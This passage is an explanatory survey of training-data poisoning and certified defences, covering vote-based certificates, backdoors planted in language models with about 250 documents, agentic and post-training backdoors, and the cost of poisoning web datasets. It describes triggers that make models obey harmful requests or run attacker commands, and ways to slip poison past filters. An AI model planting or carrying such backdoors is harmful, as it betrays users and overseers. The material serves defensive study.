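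The first step uses the fact that an extremely wide neural network behaves like a simpler kernel method, which predicts from similarities between the test example and the training examples. With strong enough regularization and two classes, the prediction is a weighted vote of the training labels, with more similar examples counting more. The adversary's best attack flips the most influential labels first, until the prediction changes. The number of flips needed determines exactly how many corrupted labels the prediction can withstand.

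On CIFAR-10, one version with ten models withstood a median of 219 label flips on correctly classified test images, while the same kind of learner with 1,000 parts withstood 173. On handwritten digits, the median was 356 with 12 parts and only 82 with 1,200. A single wide network without a partition could certify some CIFAR-10 images against up to 1,000 flips, or 2% of the labels, whereas a learner with 1,000 parts can never certify an image against more than 500.

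These results show that splitting the data can waste much of a learner's own robustness, but they don't always beat the older record. The median of 219 is well below the 392 flips at which Levine and Feizi still had 50% certified accuracy with a different network. The new certificates also cover only label flips, and they are exact only for networks of infinite width, though the approximation improves as a finite network gets wider.

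### Following every possible training run

*Abstract Gradient Training* (Sosnin, Wicker and colleagues, 2025) certifies a single network's predictions by keeping a lower and an upper bound on each weight that the adversary could produce. At every training step, the method bounds the gradients that any permitted change to the data could cause and widens the weight ranges accordingly. It limits every entry of each example's gradient to between −κ and κ, so replacing b examples can shift the summed gradient by at most 2bκ in each entry. The method certifies a prediction if every set of weights within the final ranges gives the test example the same label.

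This typically less than doubles the training time, but the ranges quickly become too wide to be useful. On handwritten digits with flipped labels, Sosnin and colleagues computed their bounds in seconds. The older Deep Partition Aggregation, with 3,000 networks, took about 20 hours but gave stronger guarantees at every budget they tested.

Part of the weakness comes from treating each weight separately, as if the adversary could choose a different set of examples to corrupt for each one. Exact optimisation over the whole training run avoids much of this weakness. On a small artificial dataset with 14 training steps, it reduced the total width of the ranges from 340 to 15, but took 54 minutes instead of two seconds.

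The guarantees were more useful when Sosnin and colleagues retrained only part of a network. In one test, they adapted a retinal scan classifier to a new kind of abnormality by training its last layer. The guaranteed accuracy stayed above the original network's accuracy unless an adversary mislabeled at least 600 of the 3,000 new scans in a batch.

### Certificates for fine-tuned language models

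A language model produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Changing an early token can change everything after it, so certifying each token separately isn't enough. Ghitu and Wicker (2026), in *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation*, let a group of models vote on each token in turn and certify a passage by its weakest vote.

They distinguish stability, meaning that no token changes, from validity, meaning that the adversary can't produce a particular harmful output. Validity can be much easier to guarantee. Suppose 250 models give 130 votes to one token, 110 to another and 10 to a harmful third. Changing about ten votes can make the second token win. For the harmful token to win, the adversary has to move 74 votes to it from the other two, leaving it with 84 and them with 83 each.

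In their largest test, Ghitu and Wicker split 50,000 examples into 500 parts of 100 and fine-tuned a separate copy of a billion-parameter model on each part. The 500 models then voted on which of 150 software tools to call. For the median test request, an adversary would have to change at least 249 examples, or 0.5% of the data, to make the system call a different valid tool. The vote chose the right tool 67% of the time, compared with 40% for the model without fine-tuning. Running the 500 models one after another on a single graphics processor increased the response time from 0.3 to 150 seconds.

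Certificates for longer text were much weaker. Plain voting among 20 models trained on human preferences between answers certified, on average, about the first six tokens against one changed example and the first one or two against five changed examples. A run-off, in which the models vote again between the two leading tokens, raised these averages to about eight tokens against one changed example and three to five against five.

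The certificates can understate how well voting works against actual attacks. With 20 parts, they can cover at most about ten changed examples. Ghitu and Wicker ran an existing attack that poisoned 10% of the preference data. It succeeded up to 49% of the time against a single model, but less than 6% against the vote.

These certificates cover only the fine-tuning data. All the models start from the same pretrained model, so any poison in the pretraining data could affect every vote.

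### Why the exact number is hard to compute

Gupta and colleagues studied the fewest label flips needed for a linear rule to give the target the answer the attacker wants. This number equals the fewest training mistakes any linear rule can make while giving that answer. Finding it is NP-complete, so no known algorithm solves every large case quickly.

The proof encodes a well-known graph problem called vertex cover, which can be pictured as placing guards at as few road junctions as possible so that every road has a guard on at least one end. Gupta and colleagues turn each junction into a training example with one label and each road into an example with the other. They choose the features so that a linear rule can give the target the adversary's desired answer only if the adversary flips at least one of the three labels belonging to each road and its two ends. Flipping a junction's label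 is always at least as good as flipping a road's, so the minimum number of flips equals the minimum number of guards.

This is consistent with the fast exact certificates for wide networks. Mohgaonkar and colleagues certify one learner, whose output is a simple weighted vote of the labels, whereas Gupta and colleagues consider every linear rule because their adversary doesn't know how the bank will choose among them.

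To get a lower bound, Gupta and colleagues split the training set into small parts, compute the exact minimum number of mistakes for each part and add up the results. The best rule for the whole set makes at least that many mistakes in each part, so the sum can't exceed its total. For an upper bound, they add many copies of the target with the desired label, train an ordinary linear classifier and count its mistakes on the original data.

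The two bounds are often far apart. For 11,200 loan applications, the lower bound averages 111 flips and the upper bound 3,548. For 1,404 handwritten digits, the averages are 0.03 and 11. On census data with about 80,000 training examples, the lower bound is zero for about 85% of test points, although it exceeds 500 for 5%. The upper bounds can show that a prediction is fragile, but for most test points the lower bounds are too small to show that it is safe.

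### A stable prediction can still be wrong

A certificate can be large even when the prediction is wrong. A bank that refuses every applicant can certify each decision against any number of corrupted examples. Certificates based on votes have the same limitation, because if 180 of 250 models make the same mistake, the certificate is as large as it would be if they were right.

In *Robustly-reliable learners under poisoning attacks*, Balcan, Blum, Hanneke and Sharma study a stronger guarantee. Their learner gives each test example a label and a corruption level η. The label is guaranteed to be correct if the true rule belongs to the hypothesis class and the adversary has corrupted at most a fraction η of the training data. The learner abstains if it can't guarantee anything.

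Suppose the bank considers only income cutoffs. The best cutoff that approves a certain applicant makes 40 mistakes on the records, and the best one that refuses makes 300. If refusal were correct, the true cutoff would make at least 300 mistakes, and all of them would have to be on corrupted records. The bank can therefore approve the applicant and guarantee that this is correct if the adversary corrupted at most 299 records. (The 40 mistakes also show that at least 40 records are corrupt, since some cutoff is perfect on the clean data.)

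The learner can find these two numbers by adding n + 1 copies of the applicant with one label, looking for the rule with the fewest mistakes, and repeating this with the other label. For linear rules, this requires the number that Gupta and colleagues proved hard to compute, but the learner can use their lower bound instead. If the lower bound on the flips needed for the opposite answer is 500, the prediction is correct against up to 499 corrupted examples. This holds only if some linear rule fits the clean data perfectly, which may not be true of real loan or census records.

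Balcan and colleagues also show exactly when any learner can guarantee a prediction in this way. At corruption level η, every hypothesis that disagrees with the true one on at most 2ηn of the n clean training examples must give the test point the same label as the true one. If one of them gives a different label, the adversary can relabel half of the training examples on which it disagrees with the true hypothesis, and the learner then can't tell which of the two is true. For halfspaces through the origin in nine dimensions, with data spread evenly in every direction and 1% corruption, a learner with a large enough training set can guarantee its predictions for over 80% of test points.

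When no hypothesis is perfect, the guarantee has to be weaker. The learner can be wrong about a test point only if every hypothesis with low error is also wrong about it.

The learner must abstain on an applicant if two rules in the class fit the training set perfectly but disagree about that applicant, even if nobody has corrupted any examples. A large neural network can usually fit its training data with either answer for a new input, so this guarantee would cover almost no predictions. *Regularized Robustly Reliable Learners and Instance Targeted Attacks* (Blum and Saless, 2024) modifies the definition so that it can still certify some predictions for such flexible classes.

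## Why can a fixed number of documents poison language models of different sizes?

Certificates for fine-tuned language models don't cover pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text, much of it from the public web. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) found that about 250 poisoned documents could plant a simple backdoor in models of every size they tested. A backdoor is behaviour that appears only when the input contains a chosen trigger, such as an unusual phrase.

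The bounds on targeted poisoning limit the damage from a fixed number b of corrupted examples to order db/n, which shrinks as the training set grows. But they measure errors on inputs from the clean distribution, where the trigger practically never occurs, so a backdoor can succeed while adding almost nothing to the error they measure. Theorems support this explanation for simple classifiers, but for language models it is an inference.

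### The same count at every size

Souly and colleagues trained models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers in a network. They trained each size on about 20 tokens per parameter, a standard ratio for using computing power well. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and twice that amount, so the training sets ranged from 6 billion to 260 billion tokens. Each set contained 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random positions. They ran each combination three times, producing 72 models in total.

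The backdoor made a model produce gibberish after the trigger. Souly and colleagues measured this by the rise in perplexity, which is higher for more random text. Text was visibly garbled when perplexity rose by 50. The attack failed at every model size with 100 poisoned documents, but with 250 it raised perplexity by more than 200 at every size by the end of training.

The table shows the runs with 250 documents and 20 tokens per parameter. The last column gives approximate values from charts by Anthropic, an AI company that took part in the study.

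| Parameters | Training tokens | Poisoned share | Rise in perplexity late in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 600 million | 12 billion | 0.0035% | 240 |
| 2 billion | 40 billion | 0.001% | 410 to 520 |
| 7 billion | 140 billion | 0.0003% | 400 to 500 |
| 13 billion | 260 billion | 0.00016% | 400 to 500 |

The poisoned share of the training data falls about 22-fold from the first row to the last, but the backdoor gets no weaker. Models of the same size also learned the backdoor after seeing about the same number of poisoned documents, whether they trained on half or twice the usual amount of text.

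In a second set of experiments, Souly and colleagues continued training Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion parameters, to make it switch from English to German after a trigger. They varied the poisoned share from 0.1% to 5%, and success again depended mainly on how many poisoned examples the model had seen. They also inserted the poison at three points in Pythia's training, the last after about four times as much clean text as the first. Four fully poisoned batches, or about 4,100 examples, were enough each time. The number again didn't grow with the clean data, but it was much larger than 250. Part of the reason may be that the poison was less efficient when more of it was packed into each batch.

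The pattern also held in fine-tuning. Souly and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, an open chat model, to obey harmful requests only when the trigger was present. For a given number of poisoned examples, increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples made little difference, and they found the same with GPT-3.5 Turbo. However, the clean data they added were harmless requests. The number of harmful requests paired with refusals always equalled the number of poisoned examples, so the extra data had little to do with the behaviour the attacker wanted to change.

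Anthropic says the pretraining result concerns simple backdoors with low-stakes behaviour, and that it is unclear whether the pattern holds for larger models or more harmful behaviour. Further training on clean text slowly weakened the language-switching backdoor. Souly and colleagues also report that their pretraining backdoors didn't persist through the later training that turns a model into an assistant.

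### Larger models and harder behaviour

*Gaperon* (2025) planted language-switching triggers in the training data of English and French language models with up to 24 billion parameters. The triggers worked over 89% of the time in the model with 1.5 billion parameters and over 98% of the time in those with 8 and 24 billion. But each trigger had 25,600 poisoned examples, so the result doesn't show how few would have been enough.

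A more harmful backdoor seems to need far more than 250 documents. Hu, Hu and colleagues (*Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, 2026) tried to get a model that operates a computer to run an attacker's command. They poisoned only the pretraining data, so the backdoor had to survive several later stages of clean training. They counted an attack as successful if the model issued the command at least once in 32 attempts.

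With 0.1% of the data poisoned, or about 500,000 documents, and an ordinary-looking trigger, the attack succeeded on 13% of test prompts at 0.6 billion parameters, 52% at 1.7 billion and 93% at 4 billion. A rare character string worked much less well as a trigger, with 10.5% success in the largest model. Hu and colleagues then tested the rare string in that model with fewer poisoned documents. Success was 20% in the comparison run, 0.8% with about 50,000 documents and 1.4% with 2,500. These were single runs, so the difference between the last two is probably noise. The model never issued the command on the same tasks without the trigger, so 2,500 documents planted a backdoor, though a very weak one.

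All of these models trained on 100 billion tokens, so the experiment can't separate the effect of the number of poisoned documents from the effect of their share of the data. It does suggest that larger models are more vulnerable to the same amount of poison. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026) reports the opposite trend for a different kind of attack, which shifts a model's preference between named entities. Before fine-tuning, the effect was about as strong at every model size. After fine-tuning, a model with 65 million parameters kept about 40% of the effect, while models with 709 million and 1.3 billion parameters kept less than 15%.

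### No clean examples to outvote

In the rare-occupation attack, the adversary had to overwrite a small group's clean records, and the number of those records grows with the training set. A trigger creates a new group that has no clean records to overwrite.

Suppose the bank's application form has an optional reference code, and no genuine applicant has ever entered the code 777. An attacker adds some fake records of applicants who entered it and repaid. If the bank's rules can treat this code separately, a rule can approve everyone who enters it and still fit every genuine record. Another million genuine records wouldn't change that, because none of them would contain the code.

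The bank's adversarial risk can still be very low, because the code 777 has probability zero in the clean distribution. A bound of order db/n on this risk therefore does not limit errors for applicants who enter the code.

If each genuine record contains the code with probability p, the poisoned records must outweigh about pn genuine ones. A phrase that appears in one document in a million has about 155 clean occurrences in a corpus of 155 million documents, and about 1,550 in a corpus ten times as large. By this reasoning, the required number of poisoned documents should stay fixed for a trigger that never occurs in clean text, but grow with the corpus for a common one. The experiments above don't test whether it grows for common triggers, because Hu and colleagues used their ordinary-looking trigger only at the 0.1% rate.

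General damage to a model does seem to depend on the poisoned share of its training data. In *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026) trained language models on larger shares of poison and did not look for a backdoor. The relative rise in perplexity on clean text was roughly proportional to a power of the poisoned share, though the exponent changed with model size and training time.

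Halder and colleagues also show that if the training objective changes smoothly with the poisoned share, the damage should generally grow as the square of that share. Near the parameters that are best for clean data, the poison moves the parameters in proportion to its share, and the error grows as the square of that distance. Their measured exponents weren't whole numbers, so real training doesn't fit this account exactly. Still, a fixed number of documents should do less general damage as the corpus grows, as db/n suggests, while a backdoor can remain just as strong.

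### The best learner and ordinary training

The bounds of order dη also describe the best possible learner, whereas developers ordinarily train a single network on every document. A partition-and-vote learner could instead split the corpus among 1,000 models and have them vote. The 250 poisoned documents would then reach at most 250 models, and at least 750 would never see the trigger.

A language model learns by small updates, each based on a batch of documents. The number of poisoned documents needed probably stays constant because their updates add up, while clean documents mostly push the model in unrelated directions. This explanation isn't established, but if it is right, more clean text adds more updates but cancels few of the poisoned ones.

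Souly and colleagues similarly suggest that a model needs a certain number of successive updates on poisoned data. They also point out that larger models learn from fewer examples, which could offset some dilution by clean text. Clean text does have some effect, though, since it slowly weakened the language-switching backdoor.

### VC dimension gives no usable number

For a linear rule with a constant term, the VC dimension d is one more than the number of features. For common feedforward networks, known bounds on d grow at least in proportion to the number of parameters. A language model chooses among many tokens, so a theory for two labels doesn't apply directly. But even if we ignore this and set d equal to the number of parameters, the result is useless.

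If ordinary documents are about as long as the poisoned ones, the model with 13 billion parameters trained on about 155 million documents. With 250 of them poisoned, ηd is about 21,000 and the upper bound of 42ηd is about 880,000, although an error rate can't exceed 1. The bound would require about 55 trillion documents to guarantee a risk of at most 1% against a single poisoned document. Even the guarantee without an attacker, d/n, is about 84.

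The lower bound is at its cap of 1%, and the worst-case distribution behind it may look nothing like ordinary text.

The product ηd is about 21,000 for all four models in the table, because the training data grew in proportion to the number of parameters, and db/n doesn't shrink if d grows as fast as n. This proportional growth doesn't seem to fully explain the constant count. When Souly and colleagues varied the training data fourfold at a fixed model size, the number of poisoned documents still mattered more than their share of the data.

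### Memorization capacity

In *Excess Capacity and Backdoor Poisoning*, Manoj and Blum (2021) propose a different measure for backdoors, called memorization capacity. The memorization capacity of a learning problem is the largest number of separate sets of inputs that the hypothesis class can label in every possible way without changing its predictions on clean data, except on a set of inputs with probability zero.

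Suppose the bank's rules can approve or refuse each of ten occupations, but real applicants have only seven of them. For any labeling of the other three, the class contains a rule that fits it and is still right about every real applicant. The class's memorization capacity is therefore 3, while its VC dimension is 10. In general, the memorization capacity is at most the VC dimension.

Manoj and Blum assume that some hypothesis is perfect on clean data and that the learner picks a hypothesis with the fewest mistakes on its training data. The attacker may use any trigger from a given collection, as long as the trigger doesn't change the true label of real inputs. If the class can memorize the set of inputs that one of these triggers produces, a backdoor attack succeeds with on the order of

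(d + ln(1/δ))/ε

poisoned examples, where ε is the share of triggered inputs on which the attack may fail and δ is the probability that the whole attack fails. The number of clean examples doesn't appear in the formula. If the class can't memorize any such set, no attack meets their definition of success.

Two linear problems with the same VC dimension can have very different memorization capacities. For example, halfspaces through the origin with 1,000 features have VC dimension d = 1,000. If the clean data fill a solid region in every direction, the memorization capacity is zero, because any halfspace other than the true one misclassifies part of the region. If the clean data use only 900 of the 1,000 dimensions, the capacity is at least 100, because the rule can be changed in the unused directions without affecting its predictions on the clean data.

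The theorem shows how a fixed number of poisoned examples can work at any training set size, but it doesn't explain why 250 documents were enough. Its formula depends on the VC dimension d and would require billions of poisoned examples for a large network, and more for larger models. Unlike the learner in the theorem, language models also don't fit their pretraining data perfectly.

### When one example is enough

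Peinemann, Arnold and colleagues (2025) proved in *Provable one-poison backdoor attacks on linear models and ReLU neural networks* that a single poisoned example can plant a backdoor in a linear model. The attacker doesn't need to see the clean data, but must know how many clean examples there are (n), a limit R on their length as vectors, the learning algorithm and a limit on the model's outputs.

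The classifier in the theorem minimises half the squared length of its weight vector plus C times the sum of the hinge losses. Its weight vector then equals C times a sum of the training examples, each multiplied by the sign of its label and by a coefficient between 0 and 1. The coefficient is 1 if the example's score for the correct label is below 1.

Suppose the poisoned example has length r and label +1, and the cosine of its angle to every clean example is between −τ and τ. If its score were below 1, it would add Cr² to its own score, and the n clean examples could subtract at most CnτRr. This is impossible if

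r² > nτRr + 1/C,

because the score would then be above 1 after all. Once the model has learned the poisoned example, adding a large enough multiple of it to any input makes the model predict +1.

If the clean data have no component in the direction of the poisoned example, τ is zero and the condition becomes r > 1/√C. This condition doesn't depend on the training size, provided C stays fixed as data are added. If the learner averages the losses instead of adding them, C shrinks as 1/n and the required length grows as √n. Peinemann and colleagues prove that when τ is zero, the poisoning leaves predictions on clean data exactly the same.

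If the clean data do vary in the chosen direction, r must grow roughly in proportion to n. With 10,000 clean examples and 10,000 features, a random direction usually has τ of at most about 0.05. The theorem then requires a poisoned example about 500 times as long as the longest clean one, which a simple check of input sizes would catch. Much shorter examples worked in the experiments on real datasets, but Peinemann and colleagues didn't study whether a defender could detect them. They also extend the theorem to sufficiently wide neural networks, with further assumptions about how far training moves the weights and how sharply the output can change.

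*Why Backdooring Neural Networks is so Easy?* (Seddik and Seddik, 2026) analyses how strong a trigger must be when the clean data vary in every direction. The model is a single artificial neuron trained on Gaussian data, a small share π of which carries a trigger of strength α.

In a purely linear model, the poison shifts the weights in proportion to πα. The trigger then moves a test input by α, so the total effect is of order πα². A neuron that can also learn a quadratic feature learns to detect the trigger, with an effect of order πα⁴. If the poisoned share π falls 22-fold, as it did between the smallest and largest models of Souly and colleagues, the trigger must be 4.7 times as strong to have the same effect on the linear model, but only 2.2 times as strong for the neuron with the learned feature. In both cases, accuracy on clean data changes only by order π².

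Seddik and Seddik present this as a possible mechanism for the constant count. But in their model, a trigger of fixed strength still requires a fixed share of the data. Learning features reduces the effect of dilution by clean data but doesn't remove it.

### Attacks at successive stages of training

After pretraining, developers usually fine-tune a model on example answers and then train it on human preferences between answers, often with data from different suppliers. In *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training*, Sanderson, Wang and colleagues (2026) poisoned the data for both stages in models with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters. Their backdoor made the model answer harmful requests when the prompt contained a trigger phrase.

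Poisoning 90 of the 4,500 refusals in the fine-tuning data (2%) produced a backdoor that worked over 90% of the time. Clean preference training then reduced its success rate to nearly zero, although the preference data weren't designed to counter the trigger. So a backdoor may not survive clean training even if the clean data don't contain its trigger. Clean training may teach a model to refuse harmful requests so generally that it refuses them even when the trigger is present.

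Preference training suppressed the backdoor, but it could return when the attacker also poisoned the preference data. Sanderson and colleagues first tested this with direct preference optimization, which trains the model on pairs of better and worse answers. In the smallest model, poisoning up to 4% of the refusals alone had no effect after preference training. Poisoning 1.5% of the preference pairs alone gave 92.8% success, and poisoning both 0.5% of the refusals and 1% of the pairs gave 100%.

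The last two percentages refer to different datasets, so they don't represent the same number of examples, although Sanderson and colleagues describe them as equal budgets.

The interaction was stronger when the preference data trained a separate reward model, which then scored the language model's answers during reinforcement learning. Poisoning both stages produced a strong backdoor in the larger models but not in the smallest, while poisoning either stage alone had almost no effect.

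These results come from attacks that used the same trigger at both stages, as one attacker or a coordinated group might. When Sanderson and colleagues used a different trigger at each stage, as independent attackers would, the poison from the later stage dominated. With a separate reward model, both triggers had at most a negligible effect.

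## What do the bounds imply for protecting a training set?

Whoever maintains a training set can control b, the number of corrupted examples, more directly than the other two numbers in the bound db/n. Checking where data come from and limiting how much each contributor can supply both lower b. Random inspection protects less well, because an attack on one target can involve too few examples for a sample to catch. Such an attack is also hard to detect from overall test accuracy, which it barely changes.

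### Rows, accounts and domains

The theory counts corrupted examples individually, but an attacker often takes over an account, a supplier or a website, and with it every record it provides. Suppose one large loan broker supplies 50,000 of the bank's million records, and 950 small brokers supply 1,000 each. An attacker who takes over the large broker controls only one of 951 contributors, but 5% of the records. With d = 10, the bound of 42ηd is then 2,100%, and a bound above 100% guarantees nothing.

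If the bank keeps at most 1,000 records per broker, it loses about 5% of its data, but η falls from 5% to about 0.1%. The cap fails if the attacker can register 50 brokers as easily as one. The bank should therefore apply the cap to something hard to duplicate, such as a licensed company, rather than to an email address.

The bank can gain more by recording which broker supplied each row. In *On the Sample Complexity of Adversarial Multi-Source PAC Learning*, Konstantinov, Frantar and colleagues (2020) studied training data from several sources of equal size, some of them corrupt. For each pair of sources, their learner measures the largest difference in any rule's error rate between the two. It keeps each source that is close, by this measure, to at least half of the others. If fewer than half the sources are corrupt, the excess error goes to zero as the number of rows per source grows.

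A learner that merges all the rows loses this protection. If 10% of the sources are corrupt, then for some distribution, more than 5% of training sets give it an error above 1.4%, however many rows they contain. Adding sources without adding rows to each one doesn't remove the problem for any learner, although the error an attacker can force this way is much smaller.

These results concern overall error, so a corrupt broker who lies only about beekeepers might pass the comparison. Partition and vote can handle this targeted attack if the bank puts all of a broker's records in the same part. This calculation is not from the literature. After the cap, a corrupt broker has 1,000 records. If the bank treats them as 1,000 unrelated corrupted examples, the guarantee of 42db/n is 44%. If it instead divides the 951 brokers among seven parts, the attacker can affect only one of the seven models, and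 the same proof gives 0.044% because b now counts corrupt brokers instead of corrupt records.

The calculation assumes that all honest brokers draw their customers from the same population. If one broker serves nearly all the beekeepers, the other six models are trained on very few of them, and the vote may be wrong even without an attack.

For web data, the natural unit to cap is often the domain. *Anti-AI in the Wild* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) traced pages from a site that traps crawlers in an endless maze of generated text. Common Crawl, a public web archive that supplies many language-model datasets, had stored 495 distinct documents from the site in six months. A cap of ten documents per domain would have removed almost all of them, but it would do little against an attacker who posts comments on thousands of other people's websites.

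### What attackers can reach

*Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) measured how much it would cost an outsider to tamper with well-known datasets. Many image datasets are only lists of web addresses with captions, and each user downloads the images separately. When a domain on the list expires, anyone can buy it and serve different images from the same addresses. For $60 a year, an attacker could have controlled at least 0.01% of LAION-400M, or about 40,000 images.

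In a simulated attack on that dataset, Carlini and colleagues replaced 1,000 images and left the captions unchanged. This changed the trained model's classification of a chosen image 60% of the time. They also studied Wikipedia, which publishes snapshots on a predictable schedule. They estimated that an attacker who edited each article just before the snapshot copied it could have put malicious text into 6.5% of articles. This estimate ignores bans and limits on editing. They also searched two image datasets for signs that anyone had used the expired-domain attack and found none.

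The maintainers of six datasets have since published a cryptographic hash of each image, a short code that changes if the image does, so downloaders can discard any image that has changed. But three large datasets that came out after the first version of the paper had no hashes.

Hash checks also discard harmless changes, such as resized images. Of 3.3 million images in one 2018 dataset, 2.9 million were still online in 2023, but only 1.1 million matched their original hashes. The worst-case bound suggests that this price is worth paying. Training on 1.1 million images instead of 2.9 million raises d/n about 2.6-fold. Since each corrupted example adds about d/n to the guaranteed error, this is comparable to the effect of two corrupted images. An attacker with $1,000 could have bought at least 2,600. (The images that still match may be less representative, which the bound ignores.)

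*Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* later examined text that outsiders can add to other people's pages. It found comments on 3.4% of 181,857 pages sampled from Common Crawl. In simulations, 71.9% of planted comments survived the conversion to plain text, and 5.5% of those passed the filters of one open data pipeline. The product of the three figures is 0.13%.

An attacker would thus need about 190,000 attempts to get 250 comments into the training set by trying pages at random, or about 6,300 by trying only pages with comments. Both figures assume that the websites accept the posts. The planted comments also averaged only 37.5 words, so 250 of them might not have the same effect as 250 whole poisoned documents.

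Zhang and colleagues looked for poison that people had released. Some opponents of AI run tools that feed bad text to crawlers. One of them, Poison Fountain, serves code and prose with deliberate errors, and Futurism covered its launch in January 2026. Between January and June 2026, Common Crawl stored 564 distinct documents from three such sites, all run by the tools' own developers. Zhang and colleagues also searched part of FineWeb, a public training dataset built from Common Crawl, and found one page from the maze among more than 443 million documents.

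The two crawls behind those documents held 36 captured pages from the maze, so FineWeb's processing had removed nearly all of them. Poison that looks like ordinary code passes filters much more easily. About two thirds of Poison Fountain's code samples contained errors, yet 93.6% of the code passed a standard filtering pipeline, compared with 95.0% of real code. For one kind of generated page, adding full stops to the ends of paragraphs raised the share that passed FineWeb's filters from 16.4% to 91.9%. The filters check a document's form but not whether it is correct. Zhang and colleagues did not train models on this material, so its effect on a model is unknown.

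### What a random audit can find

Suppose 100 rows in a million are corrupt, so η = 0.01%, and an inspector recognises every corrupted row on sight. A row drawn at random is clean with probability 1 − η, so an audit of k rows catches at least one corrupted row with probability

1 − (1 − η)^k.

To have a 95% chance of finding at least one corrupted row, an audit must check about k = 3/η rows, because the natural logarithm of 20 is about 3. Here that means 30,000 rows. An audit of 1,000 rows would miss all 100 corrupted ones about 90% of the time.

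Since η = b/n, the audit must cover a share 3/b of the dataset, whatever its size. If 250 documents are poisoned among 155 million, roughly the training set of the largest model in the 250-document study, the audit must cover about 1.9 million documents. Catching one corrupted row only shows that something is wrong. To have a 95% chance of finding all 100 corrupted rows in a million, the inspector would have to read all but about 500 rows.

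Real inspectors also miss some corrupted rows. An inspector who recognises only one in five needs to read about 150,000 rows, and a misleading row with a true label may look normal. Automation may not help much yet. Zhang and colleagues had six language models look for errors in Poison Fountain's output. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, the models' agreement with human annotators ranged from 0.16 to 0.57, while the annotators agreed with one another at 0.92.

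If an audit of 30,000 rows finds nothing, the bank can be 95% confident that η is below 0.01%. With d = 10, partition and vote on the full million rows then guarantees a risk of at most 4.2%. The bank could get a better guarantee by training only on the 30,000 inspected rows. If the attacker can only add records, these rows, with any bad ones removed, are a random clean sample. When some rule makes no errors, a good learner trained on them has an expected error of at most about 0.03%. Training on the full dataset may still give better results in practice, but the worst-case theory doesn't guarantee it.

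Sampling by group takes far fewer inspections when the bank can list the groups. In the attack that flips each label in a rare group with probability 1/2, about half the beekeepers' labels are false, so checking five of their records finds at least one false label about 97% of the time. With 1,000 occupations, checking five records from each takes 5,000 inspections, well below 30,000. Sampling by group fails when only the attacker knows what the group has in common, as with a backdoor trigger.

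### Why test accuracy stays high

Suppose 190 of the bank's million records describe beekeepers, and the attacker falsifies 100 of them. If the bank follows the majority in each occupation, it now gets every beekeeper wrong, but its accuracy falls by only 0.02 percentage points. A test set of 10,000 applicants contains about two beekeepers. If the bank's rule is normally right 95% of the time, chance alone moves the measured accuracy by about 0.2 points, ten times the effect of the attack.

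The adversarial risk can still be high. If 1,000 occupations are as rare as beekeeping, 19% of applicants are open to the same attack.

Alber, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks*, found a similar pattern in language models. Replacing 0.001% of the training tokens with medical misinformation made the models more likely to repeat medical errors, yet the poisoned models scored as well on standard medical benchmarks as models trained on clean data. The researchers caught 91.9% of the harmful content by checking the models' answers against a database of known medical relationships. Such a check works however the error got into the model, but it needs a trusted source of correct answers.

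### Which measure changes which number

| Measure | Effect on the bound | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Provenance checks, hashes, signatures | Lower b | Data that were bad before anyone signed them |
| Cap per contributor | Lowers b | Attackers with many accounts |
| Keeping each contributor in one part | Makes b count contributors | Contributors with very different data |
| More clean data | Raises n | Triggers that never occur in clean data |
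| Fewer features, simpler rules | Lower d | The best simple rule may be less accurate |
| Wide margin | Replaces d with (R/γ)² | The learner must make use of the margin |
| Data-efficient learner, used with partition and vote | Lowers the effective d | No guarantee without the partition |
| Partition and vote | Gives each prediction a certificate | Many models to run, each with less data |

The bound depends on the product dη, so lowering d helps as much as lowering η by the same factor, but lowering d can also make the best available rule worse. Suppose 0.1% of the data is corrupt and no rule is perfect. Ignoring constants and logarithms, the excess error √(dη) is about 22% for d = 50 and 10% for d = 10. The simpler class is then the better choice if its OPT is less than 12 percentage points higher. The constants are too uncertain for a bank to rely on these figures, but they show why a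 simpler model can be worth some lost accuracy when the bank can't verify its data.

### What official guidance recommends

The main official advice is *AI Data Security* (2025), which the US National Security Agency wrote with the US cybersecurity agency CISA, the FBI and agencies in Australia, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. It recommends using reliable sources, keeping a signed record of every change to the data, and checking hashes at download. All of these lower b, so the theory supports them.

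Hashes and signatures can't show that the data were good to begin with. New Zealand's National Cyber Security Centre and its partners note in *Artificial intelligence and machine learning* (March 2026) that a checksum does not reveal changes someone made before the data were published.

For web-crawled data, where no trusted original exists, the NSA and its partners suggest accepting an item only if many websites agree on it. An attacker then needs many sites, which helps if sites are costly to obtain. But the rule also discards true information that appears on only a few sites, and the bounds imply that a learner is easiest to mislead on rare cases. The agencies advise organisations that can't check web-crawled data properly not to use it until better ways of establishing trust exist.

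They also recommend combining several different models, because poison may reach only some of them. The theory supports this if each example goes to only one model or a few. Different models trained on the same poisoned data could all learn the same error. NCSC-NZ and its partners propose training on different datasets or subsets and investigating when the results disagree. They add that this takes more resources and may not be practical for lower-risk systems.

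Another recommendation is to outnumber the poisoned examples by adding clean data, such as slightly altered copies of existing rows. More clean data lowers db/n if b stays fixed. But if the bank copies every row equally, it copies the poisoned rows too, and η doesn't change. To copy only the clean rows, it would have to know which ones they are. Extra data may also do nothing against a backdoor, as the 250-document study found.

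The theory gives less support to anomaly detection, which can catch crude poison such as the extreme points that badly damage support vector machines. But in the attacks behind the lower bounds, the corrupted data look just like clean data from a population with a different true rule, so no statistical test on the data alone can tell the two apart.

The agencies also say that an abrupt change in a system's performance points to an attack, while a gradual one points to ordinary changes in the incoming data. An abrupt change is worth investigating, but steady accuracy is no evidence that the data are clean, because the attack on the beekeepers would cause no visible change.

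The 2025 guidance does not suggest a cap per contributor or a simpler model, and it gives no way to calculate how much corruption a system can tolerate. It recommends differential privacy only for protecting personal data, although limiting each record's influence also limits what a poisoner can do with that record.
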